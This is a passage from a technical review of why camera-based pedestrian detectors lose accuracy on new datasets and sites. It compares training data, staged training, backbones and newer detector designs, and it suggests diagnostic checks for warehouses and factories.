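| Change to Faster R-CNN | Error on Caltech afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None ("vanilla") | 20.98% | – |
| Anchor sizes fitted to the training people | 18.11% | 2.87 |
| Input images enlarged twofold | 14.37% | 3.74 |
| A different training algorithm (Adam) | 12.70% | 1.67 |
| No background examples from regions marked "ignore" | 11.37% | 1.33 |
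| Stride reduced from 16 to 8 | 10.27% | 1.10 |

Anchor sizes, enlargement and stride all depend on how large people appear in the images, and together they account for 7.7 of the 10.7 points. The training algorithm and the ignored regions are ordinary good practice, and there is no obvious reason they would do harm elsewhere. Making the changes in a different order would probably have divided the gains differently.

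The two versions of Faster R-CNN in the main study give the most direct evidence that such adjustments can backfire. After training on CityPersons, the adjusted version did better than the vanilla one on CityPersons (15.4% against 24.1%, where lower is better) but worse on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%). Anchors could explain this, because CityPersons images have about seven times as many pixels as Caltech images and people appear at different sizes.

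But all five adjustments change together in this comparison, so it does not show that anchors are responsible, and the possible mismatch in Caltech labels makes the reversal uncertain. The adjusted version also did better on Caltech→CityPersons, although its anchor sizes should have been wrong there too. CSP uses no anchors, yet its error on Caltech was 2.4 times its control's. Anchors fitted to one camera are a risk, but they cannot explain all the accuracy the tailored detectors lost.

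A proper test would train Faster R-CNN twice, changing only the anchor sizes, and score both versions on another dataset with the same labels. Neither group did this. An easier check for a finished detector is to take the anchor sizes from its configuration and calculate the best IoU between any anchor and each labelled person at the site. If the misses are concentrated among people with a low best IoU, the anchors are a likely cause.

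### The feature-alignment explanation

In their extended 2022 paper, Hasan and colleagues give another reason why general detectors lose less accuracy on new data. CSP makes its prediction in one stage, from the features around a fixed grid point. Cascade R-CNN first resamples the features inside each candidate box, using an operation called ROI-Align, and then classifies the result. The features it classifies therefore line up with the box, and the next stage can correct a box that is slightly off. Hasan and colleagues argue that this "feature alignment" helps most with small and partly hidden people in unfamiliar images.

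The mechanism is plausible, and it would fit their main table, where all three general detectors belong to the R-CNN family, which has a second stage. Their evidence for it is a set of selected images from EuroCity Persons in which CSP, trained on CityPersons, missed people that Cascade R-CNN found. They call the explanation probable but did not test it by adding or removing the alignment step. The two detectors also differ in other ways, including the use of anchors and fixed box proportions.

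The paper they cite for the claim that alignment improves generalisation is about segmenting medical images. There, aligning features means making the features from two kinds of scan resemble each other, not lining features up with a box. Alignment also cannot explain the difference between the two Faster R-CNN versions, since both have two stages.

CSP had an error of 19.6% on EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons, and 19.4% after training on EuroCity Persons itself. Cascade R-CNN, with the same backbone, had errors of 17.4% and 6.9%. Because CSP barely improved when it trained on EuroCity Persons, its misses in those images are poor evidence of trouble with unfamiliar ones. Either the design doesn't suit this dataset or the training run went badly. CSP's loss ratio here is 1.01, which looks like perfect transfer, while Cascade R-CNN's is 2.5. Anyone diagnosing a drop in accuracy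 should therefore first check that the control, the detector trained on the new data, is a good detector.

### Training data with few people or little variety

A network trained on images of the same people in the same streets can learn details that don't hold elsewhere, such as what pedestrians usually wear or where they usually appear in the frame. Caltech's training images come from one city in one season, while CityPersons' come from 18 cities and three seasons. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 60% of Caltech pedestrians are fully visible, compared with fewer than 30% in CityPersons. A detector trained on Caltech therefore learns from few examples of partly hidden people.

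Cascade R-CNN's results on CityPersons and EuroCity Persons show how much the training set can matter. According to the extended paper, the two datasets are very similar in camera position, image resolution and region, so the camera is unlikely to explain much. After training on EuroCity Persons, the detector's error on CityPersons was 10.9%, slightly lower than the control's 11.2%. After training on CityPersons, its error on EuroCity Persons was 17.4%, against the control's 6.9%. EuroCity Persons has about ten times as many labelled people in its training images.

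It also covers more cities and countries, so this result doesn't show how much is due to the number of people and how much to their variety. Hasan and colleagues blame the poor results of Caltech-trained detectors on both low density and low diversity. To separate the two effects, a developer could train the same design on two datasets with equal numbers of people, one drawn from a few places and the other from many. If the second version does much better at the new site, lack of variety is the problem, and more footage from the old places would help little.

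A buyer can't run that experiment, but can ask the supplier how many different people, places and seasons the training images contain. The buyer can then sort the people the detector missed at the site by clothing, posture and visibility. If it misses people in hooded cold-store suits more often than others, and the training images show nobody dressed that way, that suggests the training data is the cause.

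### Different labelling rules

A detector learns its annotators' labeling habits along with what people look like. When the test labels follow different rules, a good detection can count as an error, so part of the measured drop in accuracy may not occur in actual use.

Boxes can differ in width, and also in whether they cover the whole body or only the visible part. Zhang and colleagues note that the boxes in INRIA, Caltech and KITTI cover the full body, including hidden parts. If a detector has learned this rule and the site's annotators box only what they can see, even a perfect full-body box fails to match the annotation when less than half of its area is visible. If a pallet hides the lower 60% of a worker, the IoU is 0.4, and the software records a missed person and a false positive.

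Datasets also differ in who counts as a pedestrian. Cityscapes labels cyclists as "rider", not "person". For CityPersons, annotators marked posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore, so a detector's box around a mannequin does not count as an error. At a site where annotators mark no such regions, the same box counts as a false alarm.

To check for a difference in box rules, testers can rescore the same boxes with a looser overlap limit, such as an IoU of 0.3. If many misses disappear along with false positives in the same place, the detector probably found those people but drew their boxes differently. Testers should look at some of these pairs, because a looser limit also accepts bad boxes. Agreeing on one rule before labelling the site's images avoids the problem.

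### How much a mismatch in class names explains

A detector's score can also fall because datasets use different names for the same object. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of visual differences between datasets, using COCO, Objects365 (another set of everyday photos with many more classes), Cityscapes and BDD100K.

The paper's main table and its text are inconsistent about which dataset in each pair the detector trained on. The table's headings, which put the training sets in the columns, are almost certainly right. According to the abstract, the worst failures occur when a detector goes from a specific setting, such as driving, to a general one, and the table matches this only if the columns are the training sets. A later table also gives 0.268 for a detector trained on Objects365 and tested on Cityscapes, before any names are matched, and the main table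 has that value in the Objects365 column and the Cityscapes row.

Chakraborty and colleagues first scored only the classes whose names appear in both datasets. They then replaced each predicted class with the test dataset's closest label, using CLIP, a model that measures how similar two phrases are in meaning. The boxes stayed the same. These are average precision scores, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95:

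| Transfer | Exact names | Names matched by meaning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO→Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.402 |
| BDD100K→Cityscapes | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.402 |
| Cityscapes→BDD100K | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.298 |
| Objects365→COCO | 0.286 | 0.322 | 0.376 |

In the full table, matching names by meaning gained at most 0.036. For Cityscapes→BDD100K, it recovered about 5% of the gap to the control, so nearly all of the loss had other causes. Names mattered more where the gap was small. For Objects365→COCO, matching them closed 40% of the gap.

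Two other tables in the same paper exceed this limit, with gains of 0.25 for Objects365→BDD100K and 0.15 for Objects365→Cityscapes, compared with 0.029 and 0.028 in the main comparison. In one of them, the detector trained on Objects365 would score 0.580 on BDD100K, nearly twice the score of the detector trained on BDD100K itself. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the figure of 0.036 needs checking against their code when they release it.

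These scores cover many classes, while a pedestrian detector has only one, so differences in class names should matter even less for it. The study doesn't cover the rules for drawing boxes, since matching class names doesn't move any box. Its results support looking for visual causes first, but they don't rule out a problem with how people are labelled.

### Person size and image resolution

People who appear much smaller or larger than those in the training images are harder to find, even for a detector without anchors. Enlarging the images improved Faster R-CNN's results on Caltech more than any other adjustment did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a closer match with the ImageNet photos. Enlarging them further brought no more improvement.

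A good headline score can hide high error on people who appear small in the image. After training on CrowdHuman alone, Cascade R-CNN had an error of 3.4% on Caltech's "Reasonable" subset, compared with 6.2% for the version trained on Caltech. But on people 50 to 75 pixels tall, its error was 11.2%, compared with 7.4% for the Caltech version. Cascade R-CNN's drop in accuracy on EuroCity Persons was also larger for people of this size than in the headline score. Its error on them was 40.5% after training on CityPersons and 12.6% after training on EuroCity Persons.

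Software often shrinks images before passing them to the network. If it reduces a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, a 90-pixel person becomes 30 pixels tall, so the size after shrinking is the one that matters.

Testers can make two checks without retraining the detector. They can plot the miss rate against people's height in pixels, then compare the heights where misses are common with the heights in the training data. They can also run the detector on the same images at, say, 1, 1.5 and 2 times their original size. If it finds small people in the enlarged images that it missed in the originals, the images had enough detail but the people were at the wrong scale. If it doesn't, the camera may have recorded too little detail, and enlarging an image cannot add any.

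### Camera height, angle and lens

A camera near the ceiling changes a person's apparent shape as well as their size. If the camera is 6 metres up and a 1.8-metre person stands 2 metres to one side of the point directly below it, they span about 7 degrees of the view from head to feet and roughly 6 degrees across the shoulders, so their bounding box is almost square. Street datasets filmed from cars contain hardly any boxes like this.

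Wide lenses distort the image. In *PPD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected more than 330,000 fisheye images from 12 car parks, where many of the pedestrians were crouching, lying down or partly hidden by cars. They trained a separate version of CenterNet, a one-stage, anchor-free detector, on each of four public datasets and tested these versions on the fisheye images without further training. Their average precision at an IoU of 0.75 was between 29.3 and 32.1, compared with 43.4 for a version trained on the fisheye images.

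The four versions were within 3 points of each other, although their training data ranged from a street dataset filmed in one city (KITTI) to crowds of many kinds (WiderPerson). The best of them was more than 11 points from the control. All four training sets probably lacked something that the car parks had, but the test doesn't show what, because posture, lighting and how much of the body was hidden changed along with the lens. Wu and colleagues also removed distorted and blurred people when selecting images, which probably made the lens matter less. For hidden people, they estimated the size of the box from an average body and the distance to the camera, so part of the gap could come from their labels, particularly at the strict limit of 0.75.

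To check whether lens distortion causes misses, testers can correct it in software and run the detector on the corrected images. If the detector now finds people near the edges of the frame that it missed before, distortion was the cause. To check the effect of camera angle, they can group the labelled people by how steeply the camera looks down at them and compare the miss rates, ideally among people of similar pixel height. A short trial with a second camera mounted lower in the same aisle tests the angle more directly, because the people, clothing and lighting stay the same.

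### Unfamiliar backgrounds

A detector learns what isn't a person from the backgrounds in its training images. It may give high scores to upright, roughly person-sized objects that never appeared in those images, such as a rolled-up tarpaulin or a jacket on a hook.

Newer datasets also have the recognisable look that Torralba and Efros described. Chakraborty and colleagues showed 78 people pairs of images from four datasets and asked whether both images came from the same one. The answers were right 84% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues add that people and backgrounds can change separately, since a new city can have similar pedestrians in very different surroundings. Neither result measures how much accuracy a detector loses when only the background changes.

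False alarms from the background show up in MR⁻² as missed people. Suppose a detector scores people at a new site exactly as before, but gives the racking there scores of 0.6. To stay at 0.1 false positives per image, the scoring software has to raise the threshold from 0.5 to above 0.6, and everyone with a score between the two thresholds becomes a miss. The published figure would make it look as if the detector can no longer see some people, although only its response to the background has changed.

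Testers can separate false alarms from missed people by running the detector on footage from an empty shift, where every box is a false alarm. They can count the boxes at the intended threshold and sort them by object. If a few objects account for most of the boxes, the background is a likely cause. Testers can also compare the miss rate at a fixed threshold before and after the move, because false alarms don't affect that rate.

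### Confidence scores that no longer mean the same

A detector is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that detectors often become miscalibrated on new data, sometimes only for certain object sizes or parts of the image. A detector may become overconfident, giving high scores to wrong boxes, or underconfident, giving low scores to correct ones.

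If every score were a third lower at a new site, the boxes would stay in the same order, so MR⁻² would not change. But a person who used to score 0.6 would now score 0.4, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss them.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the boxes into bands by score, take the difference between the average score and the share of correct boxes in each band, and average the differences in proportion to the number of boxes:

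calibration error = sum over bands of (boxes in band ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose 200 boxes have an average score of 0.9 and 70% are correct, while 100 boxes average 0.6 and 30% are correct. The calibration error is (200 ÷ 300) × 0.2 + (100 ÷ 300) × 0.3, or about 0.23. The formula ignores whether scores are too high or too low, so testers should also look at each score band. Here, both bands show overconfidence. The calculation also leaves out people who got no box, so a detector can have a low calibration error and a high miss rate.

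### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom at the new site | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The control does badly too | Hard images, or a design or training run that doesn't suit them | Train a second design on the same images |
| Misses concentrate at certain pixel heights | Anchors or person size | Calculate each person's best anchor overlap; rerun on resized images |
| Misses concentrate among crouching or stretched-out people | Fixed box proportions, or few such people in training | Compare the width and height of missed people with the detector's boxes |
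| Many misses have a false positive in the same place | Different box rule | Rescore at an IoU of 0.3 and inspect the pairs |
| Misses concentrate among people with unusual clothing or partly hidden bodies | Little variety in the training data | Look for similar people in the training images |
| Misses increase near the edges of the image | Lens distortion | Correct the distortion and rerun |
| Misses increase where the camera looks down steeply | Camera height or angle | Compare with a lower camera in the same aisle |
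| The same objects set off false alarms repeatedly | Unfamiliar background | Run the detector on images without people |
| MR⁻² matches the control's, but the old threshold gives more misses or false alarms | Shifted confidence scores | Compare score and share correct in each band |

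## Choosing a detector and training data for a place it has not seen

A new site rarely has labelled images, so whoever equips it has to choose among detectors trained elsewhere. They have to consider each detector's design, backbone, training data and the order in which it trained on that data. Most of the controlled evidence comes from Hasan and colleagues, who trained the same detector on different data and compared the results. All their test sets show streets filmed from cars, so the results rank the options on streets but can't predict the error rate in a warehouse.

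### Varied data or data close to the site

These are their scores for Cascade R-CNN with the HRNet backbone, as MR⁻² on the "Reasonable" subset. The first row is the control.

| Training data | Caltech | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test set's own training images | 6.2% | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| CityPersons | 8.8% | – | 17.4% |
| EuroCity Persons | 8.1% | 10.9% | – |
| CrowdHuman | 3.4% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
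| Wider Pedestrian | 3.2% | 16.0% | 16.1% |

A detector trained on CrowdHuman's web photos had a much lower error on Caltech than one trained on Caltech itself. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, it had a higher error than a detector trained on the dataset being tested. Training on Wider Pedestrian gave the same pattern.

Hasan and colleagues explain this by arguing that CityPersons needs training data resembling it, because its scenes are denser and more varied than Caltech's. The size of each dataset's own training set fits the results equally well. CrowdHuman has about 267 times as many different people as Caltech's training images, and training on it gave 0.55 times the control's error on Caltech. It has 18 times as many people as CityPersons, where the error was 1.3 times the control's, and 1.7 times as many as EuroCity Persons, where the error was 2.6 times the control's.

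Local images have the right camera, pixel heights and rule for drawing boxes. Outside data lack these, so they are more useful only if they teach the detector much more about what people look like. That is easy when the local images contain 1,273 people and hard when they contain 201,323. If this is right, outside data worked better than local data on Caltech mainly because Caltech's own training data are poor. The same would probably be true at a site with a few hundred labelled workers, even if its images were difficult.

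The number of people in the training data can't be the whole explanation. EuroCity Persons has 158 times as many people as Caltech, yet training on it gave a higher error on Caltech than training on Caltech itself. Its images all come from a car-mounted camera, while web photos come from many cameras and include more poses. That variety may have helped, though Hasan and colleagues didn't test it separately. The rules for drawing boxes don't explain the pattern either. Caltech and CityPersons both use boxes of fixed proportions and CrowdHuman doesn't, but training on CrowdHuman helped on Caltech and hurt on CityPersons.

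The gain on Caltech was also uneven. Training on CrowdHuman cut the error for heavily hidden people from 55.3% to 32.3%, but the error rose for people 50 to 75 pixels tall, as the previous section noted. Since "Reasonable" includes those small people, the improvement on it must come from people taller than 75 pixels. This is encouraging for a detector on a forklift, where the people in danger are close and appear large, but less so for a camera that has to find people at the far end of an aisle.

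Without labelled images from the site, the control row isn't an option, so the choice is between the other rows. When the target was CityPersons, the best single source of training data was EuroCity Persons, which has nearly the same camera position and resolution. When the target was EuroCity Persons, the best source was Wider Pedestrian, with an error of 16.1% against 17.4% for CityPersons, so similarity to the target did not guarantee a better result. Training on CityPersons was still better for detecting heavily hidden people in EuroCity Persons, with an error of 49.3% against 58.0% for Wider Pedestrian.

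Combining varied datasets helped too. Cascade R-CNN scored 12.8% on CityPersons after training on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian together, compared with 15.1% and 16.0% after training on each one alone. If no labelled data resemble the site, a detector trained on several varied datasets is probably a better choice than one trained on a single street dataset.

### Training in stages

Varied data and similar data can also be used one after the other. Hasan and colleagues call this progressive training:

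1. Train the detector on a large, varied dataset, such as Wider Pedestrian.
2. Continue training the same network on a dataset closer to the target, in their case EuroCity Persons.
3. Freeze it and test it on the target.

| Training data for Cascade R-CNN | Caltech | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons only | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian only | 3.2% | 16.0% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 2.5% | 9.7% |
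| CrowdHuman only | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| All three merged | – | 10.9% |
| CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian merged, then EuroCity Persons | – | 9.7% |

The best version, trained on Wider Pedestrian and then on EuroCity Persons, beat the controls by 3.7 points on Caltech and 1.5 on CityPersons without training on either. On Caltech, nearly all of the gain came from the varied data in Wider Pedestrian, which reached 3.2% alone. On CityPersons, EuroCity Persons alone reached 10.9%, 0.3 points better than the control, and training on Wider Pedestrian first added the other 1.2 points. A buyer seldom knows which of these two targets a new site will resemble more, and the staged detector did well on both.

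Merging all three datasets gave 10.9% on CityPersons, no better than training on EuroCity Persons alone. EuroCity Persons supplies only 17% of the images and 24% of the labelled people in the merged set, so the network trains mostly on other kinds of scene. Training on EuroCity Persons last probably lets the network adapt to it more fully. But each figure seems to come from one training run, so part of the 1.2-point advantage over merging may be luck.

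Staged training did not reduce the error on heavily hidden people in CityPersons, where the best version had an error of 37.7% and the control had 37.0%. On Caltech it cut that error from 55.3% to 31.0%, which is still high for a place where pallets and racking regularly hide people.

The second stage of training can also increase a detector's error. The extended 2022 paper by the same group adds results for CSP, the tailored detector without anchors. After training on Wider Pedestrian, CSP had an error of 3.4% on Caltech, and further training on EuroCity Persons raised it to 8.6%. With CrowdHuman as the first stage, the error rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. On CityPersons, the same second stage reduced CSP's error in both cases.

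A supplier who has trained a detector further on images from one customer's site may therefore have made it worse for the next customer. A buyer can check by asking for scores from before and after that training, on images that neither version was trained on. For a warehouse, the last training stage should use industrial images, ideally from the site itself. In the 2022 paper, a third stage on training images from the target dataset cut Cascade R-CNN's miss rate to 7.5% on CityPersons and 1.7% on Caltech.

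### General or tailored detector

The main study often compared tailored and general detectors that differed in backbone as well as design. Hasan and colleagues also ran CSP, a tailored detector, and Cascade R-CNN, a general one, with the same HRNet backbone. The two papers compared this pair in 14 frozen tests, including those with staged training, and Cascade R-CNN had the lower error in 13.

This evidence is less decisive than it looks, because nine of the 14 tests used EuroCity Persons for training or testing, and CSP's results on that dataset are suspect. As the previous section noted, its error there was 19.4% even after training on EuroCity Persons, possibly because the training run went badly. But the same trained detector had a respectable 11.5% error on CityPersons, so it had learned to find people.

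Box shape is another possible cause. *VLPD* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built on CSP that predicts only a person's height and sets the box width to 0.41 times that height. Striding people in EuroCity Persons have wider boxes than that, so such a detector would fail the overlap test on many of them regardless of its training data. Hasan and colleagues don't say whether they kept this rule. Under either explanation, the tests on EuroCity Persons don't measure how well CSP works in new places.

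Without those nine tests, five remain. Cascade R-CNN did better in four of them, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, and CSP did better in the other by 3.3 points (11.8% against 15.1% on CityPersons after training on CrowdHuman). On average, the two are almost level. This weakens the claim that general designs transfer better than tailored ones, at least when the tailored detector has an equally good backbone. A general detector is still the easier default, because it doesn't assume box proportions that a crouching worker wouldn't fit.

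In a test in *When Pedestrian Detection Meets Multi-Modal Learning*, training a detector on people only, instead of on 80 kinds of object, made far less difference than using a newer detector. On COCO's images of people, Faster R-CNN reached an average precision (AP, where higher is better) of 51.9 with all 80 classes and 54.1 with people only. DINO, a newer transformer-based detector, reached 62.3 and 61.8 respectively. These are within-dataset results, so they don't measure accuracy at a new site.

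### When the hardware is small

A truck or a cheap camera may not have the computing power to run a large backbone. Hasan and colleagues therefore replaced HRNet with MobileNet v2, a network designed for phones and embedded devices, and tested Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons again.

| Training data | HRNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons (control) | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9% | 19.1% |
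| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7% | 11.4% |

When the detector was trained and tested on CityPersons, its error was less than a point higher with the small backbone, MobileNet, than with the large one. When it was trained only on EuroCity Persons and tested on CityPersons, the gap was more than eight points, although the large backbone had transferred between those two datasets without loss. Training on Wider Pedestrian first, then EuroCity Persons, cut MobileNet's error from 19.1% to 11.4%, slightly below its error when trained on CityPersons itself. A small network can therefore do well within one dataset and much worse on new data, and varied pre-training matters more for it than for a large one.

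The small network remained weaker on heavily hidden people, at 43.4% against HRNet's 37.7% after the best training. The study gives no speeds. Only the backbone is smaller, and Cascade R-CNN's several classification stages still have to run, so a site would need to time the whole detector on its own device.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

HRNet and MobileNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image and combine the results into larger patterns layer by layer. A transformer instead divides the image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. Swin Transformer limits this calculation to windows and shifts the windows between layers so information can spread across the image. Hasan and colleagues (2022) compared Swin with HRNet in the same Cascade R-CNN detector and concluded that convolutional networks cope better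 with large domain shifts.

These are all the frozen tests in that comparison:

| Training data | Test set | HRNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Caltech | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Caltech | CityPersons | 36.5% | 41.9% |
| EuroCity Persons | CityPersons | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| CrowdHuman | Caltech | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| CrowdHuman | CityPersons | 15.1% | 16.7% |
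| CrowdHuman | EuroCity Persons | 17.9% | 21.1% |
| Wider Pedestrian | Caltech | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Wider Pedestrian | CityPersons | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian | EuroCity Persons | 16.1% | 18.1% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | Caltech | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | CityPersons | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | Caltech | 2.5% | 8.8% |
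| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | CityPersons | 9.7% | 9.5% |

HRNet wins ten of the 14 comparisons. Swin is ahead by 2.1 points on CityPersons after Wider Pedestrian training, although Hasan and colleagues write that HRNet wins "across all settings" when the training data are CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian.

Half of HRNet's wins, including the biggest, are on Caltech. Swin's error there was between 8.0% and 10.1% whatever it trained on, and training on Caltech gave 8.0%. It was weakest on people 50 to 75 pixels tall, where its error after CrowdHuman training was 37.2%, compared with 11.2% for HRNet. Something about Caltech, perhaps its low resolution, didn't suit this Swin model. On the other two test sets, HRNet wins five tests and Swin four, which is weak evidence for a general rule about convolutional networks and transformers.

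The gains each backbone made from extra data are better evidence for the claim. When trained on CityPersons alone, Swin did better on CityPersons than HRNet, with 9.2% against 11.2%. After three stages of training that ended with CityPersons, the best HRNet version reached 7.5% and the best Swin version 8.9%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that researchers had spent years tuning the training settings of convolutional networks and had only begun to tune transformers. If so, the advantage of convolutional networks would shrink as the settings for transformers improved.

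It is unclear whether the claim still holds. I found no later study that repeats the comparison with the same detector and newer backbones in frozen tests on people. The transformer in the next subsection did benefit from a large mixture of data, which is evidence against the idea that transformers can't make use of it. The choice among convolutional backbones can matter as much as the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. After training on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian together, HRNet scored 12.8% on CityPersons and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, scored 16.0%.

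### One detector pre-trained on many datasets

A buyer can use a detector that somebody else has already trained on many datasets instead of training one in stages. *When Pedestrian Detection Meets Multi-Modal Learning* presents one such detector, MMPedestron, which uses a transformer that accepts colour, infrared, depth, laser-scanner and event-camera images. Its developers trained it first on colour images of people from Objects365, COCO and CrowdHuman, then on a mixture of datasets with several kinds of sensor.

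They also report how accurate the detector was after the first stage, using colour images only. For four of the datasets this amounts to a frozen test, because the first stage included none of their images. The table compares its scores with those of five detectors that combine two sensors and were trained on the dataset being tested. The scores are AP averaged over overlap limits from 0.50 to 0.95.

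| Test set | First stage only, colour images | Five two-sensor detectors trained on this dataset | MMPedestron after both stages, two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP (low light, colour and infrared) | 50.0 | 53.6 to 59.6 | 72.6 |
| STCrowd (crowds, colour and laser scanner) | 59.5 | 49.0 to 61.5 | 74.9 |
| InOutDoor (robots, colour and depth) | 36.8 | 58.3 to 62.4 | 65.7 |
| EventPed (parks and pavements, colour and event camera) | 71.9 | 46.0 to 61.1 | 79.0 |

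On EventPed, the frozen detector beat all five detectors that had trained on EventPed, while using one sensor fewer. On InOutDoor, which comes from robotics, it trailed the weakest of them by more than 21 points. InOutDoor is probably the closest of the four datasets to a mobile machine in a building, so this result is the most relevant here, and it is discouraging. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the missing depth sensor, unfamiliar scenes or a different way of drawing boxes, which greatly lowers scores under the strict overlap limits.

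A separate test on LLVIP suggests that, in low light, adding an infrared camera might help a site more than further training on colour images. The frozen detector scored 50.0 on colour images, while the complete design scored 52.9 on colour images alone and 68.9 with infrared added.

The first training stage took 27,648 GPU hours, or 18 days on 64 graphics processors. The second took 1,056 GPU hours, about 4% as many. Few sites could repeat the first stage, but many suppliers could run a stage like the second if they started from published weights. The detector has 62 million parameters and processes 24 images a second on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. It would run much more slowly on the small computers that vehicles usually carry.

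Broad pre-training also reduced how much labelled data the detector needed later. On PEDRo, the event-camera dataset, MMPedestron reached an AP of 72.7 after fine-tuning on 10% of the training images and 73.3 after fine-tuning on all of them. The best competitor in the same table reached 68.8.

### Detectors that use language

Some newer detectors start from CLIP or a similar model trained on large numbers of captioned images to match pictures with text. In principle, this exposes the detector to far more settings than any pedestrian dataset contains.

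Liu and colleagues used CLIP to teach a pedestrian detector to recognize what surrounds people in an image. A frozen copy of CLIP labels each region of a street image with words such as "building", "tree" or "traffic sign", and the detector learns to reproduce those labels while it learns to find people. A further training step makes its features for people less like its features for everything else. On CityPersons, starting from CLIP's weights instead of the usual ImageNet weights cut the error from 10.96% to 10.13%, and adding the background labels and the further training step cut it to 9.41%.

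All these scores, like the study's results on Caltech, come from training and testing on the same dataset, so they don't show whether the detector would do better somewhere new. The list of words also had to be adjusted to the street data. With all the classes defined in Cityscapes, the labelling step raised the error to 10.40%. It helped only after the researchers shortened the list based on how often each class appears in those images. Someone would have to choose the words again for a warehouse.

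*Robust Pedestrian Detection via Constructing Versatile Pedestrian Knowledge Bank* (2024) describes another way of reusing varied data, in which a store of pedestrian features built from CrowdHuman alone supports a detector on street images. The store reduced the error from 10.0% to 7.6% on CityPersons and from 3.1% to 2.7% on Caltech. The scores without the store appear to be ordinary within-dataset results, so the gains are probably over a detector already trained on the target dataset.

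Open-vocabulary detectors let the user type the names of the objects to find. Researchers often test them "zero-shot", meaning without training on the labels of the test dataset. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports a zero-shot AP on COCO of 48.5 for its smaller version and 50.0 for its larger one. These are averages over 80 classes, so they don't show how well the detector finds people. COCO's everyday photos are also probably much closer to the detector's training images than warehouse images would be.

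*ODOV* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 46,949 images in 15 domains. Nine are art styles, which are irrelevant to a factory, but the other six are rain, haze, changed lighting, low resolution, noise and blur. In a preliminary test, F-ViT, an existing open-vocabulary detector, had an AP of 26.5 on normal images. At the stronger of two levels of each condition, its AP was 20.7 in haze and 12.3 in noise. Indoor cameras produce noisy images in poor light, so the drop of more than half in noise is relevant to a dim warehouse. The researchers' own method improved AP on the full benchmark by 1.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the backbone, which is small compared with the losses in haze and noise. These figures average over as many as 1,203 classes, so the loss for people could be larger or smaller.

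Anyone considering an open-vocabulary detector should therefore ask for its score on the person class alone. Whoever ran the evaluation can calculate it from the same boxes used for the average across classes.

### Methods built for unseen conditions

Researchers in domain generalization try to make a detector work in new conditions without training it on any images of them. *Boosting Domain Generalized and Adaptive Detection with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists results for detecting people with many methods, on driving images in four conditions. Its own detector uses the internal features of Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model, as its backbone. The researchers also used this detector to guide the training of an ordinary detector with a ResNet-101 backbone. The table compares their AP for people with that of two earlier methods, CDSD (2022) and G-NAS (2024).

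| Method | Fog, day | Rain, dusk | Rain, night | Clear, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDSD | 32.5 | 19.7 | 10.5 | 34.7 |
| G-NAS | 38.6 | 32.1 | 13.8 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion detector | 53.7 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary detector guided by it | 50.7 | 37.0 | 16.2 | 57.8 |

Since 2022, AP for people in rain at night has nearly tripled, but the best result is still only 29.7. The table has no control trained on rainy night images, so it can't show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the shift and how much from people being barely visible in the images.

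In an error analysis covering all object classes, missed objects in fog lowered the AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN by 26.1 points and that of the diffusion detector by 12.8. False positives in fog lowered it by 12.1 and 17.8 points respectively. On rainy nights, false positives lowered it by 12.0 points for Faster R-CNN and 26.9 for the diffusion detector. Fewer misses matter a lot for a vehicle that must stop for people, but a truck that keeps stopping for nothing soon annoys its operators, and somebody may switch the detector off.

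The diffusion detector takes 164 milliseconds per image on the researchers' hardware, and a truck moving at 3 metres per second travels about half a metre in that time. The guided detector doesn't run the image generator. It keeps nearly all of the diffusion detector's benefit in fog and on clear nights but loses most of it in rain at night. A site with good lighting could probably use the guided version, while a dark yard would need the slower one or a different sensor.

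## How person detectors have done in warehouses, factories and farm fields

Nearly all the scores so far come from streets. A few researchers have tested person detectors in working warehouses, public buildings and farm fields, but most used lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points. Lidar detectors have much the same problem as camera detectors, since many are trained on driving datasets and then used among racks and carts. But a buyer can't tell from their scores how many people a camera-based detector would miss.

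### How an industrial site differs from a street benchmark

| | Street benchmark | Industrial site |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor position | On a car, looking ahead | On a robot or truck, or looking down from a ceiling or crane |
| Distance to the people at risk | Often 20 m or more | Often 2 to 5 m |
| Light | Mostly daylight | Lamps, dark corners, glare from windows and doors |
| Background | Buildings, trees, cars | Racks, pallets, machines |
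| Clothing | Everyday clothes | Uniforms, reflective vests, protective suits |
| Poses | Mostly standing and walking | Also kneeling, bending, sitting and pushing carts |
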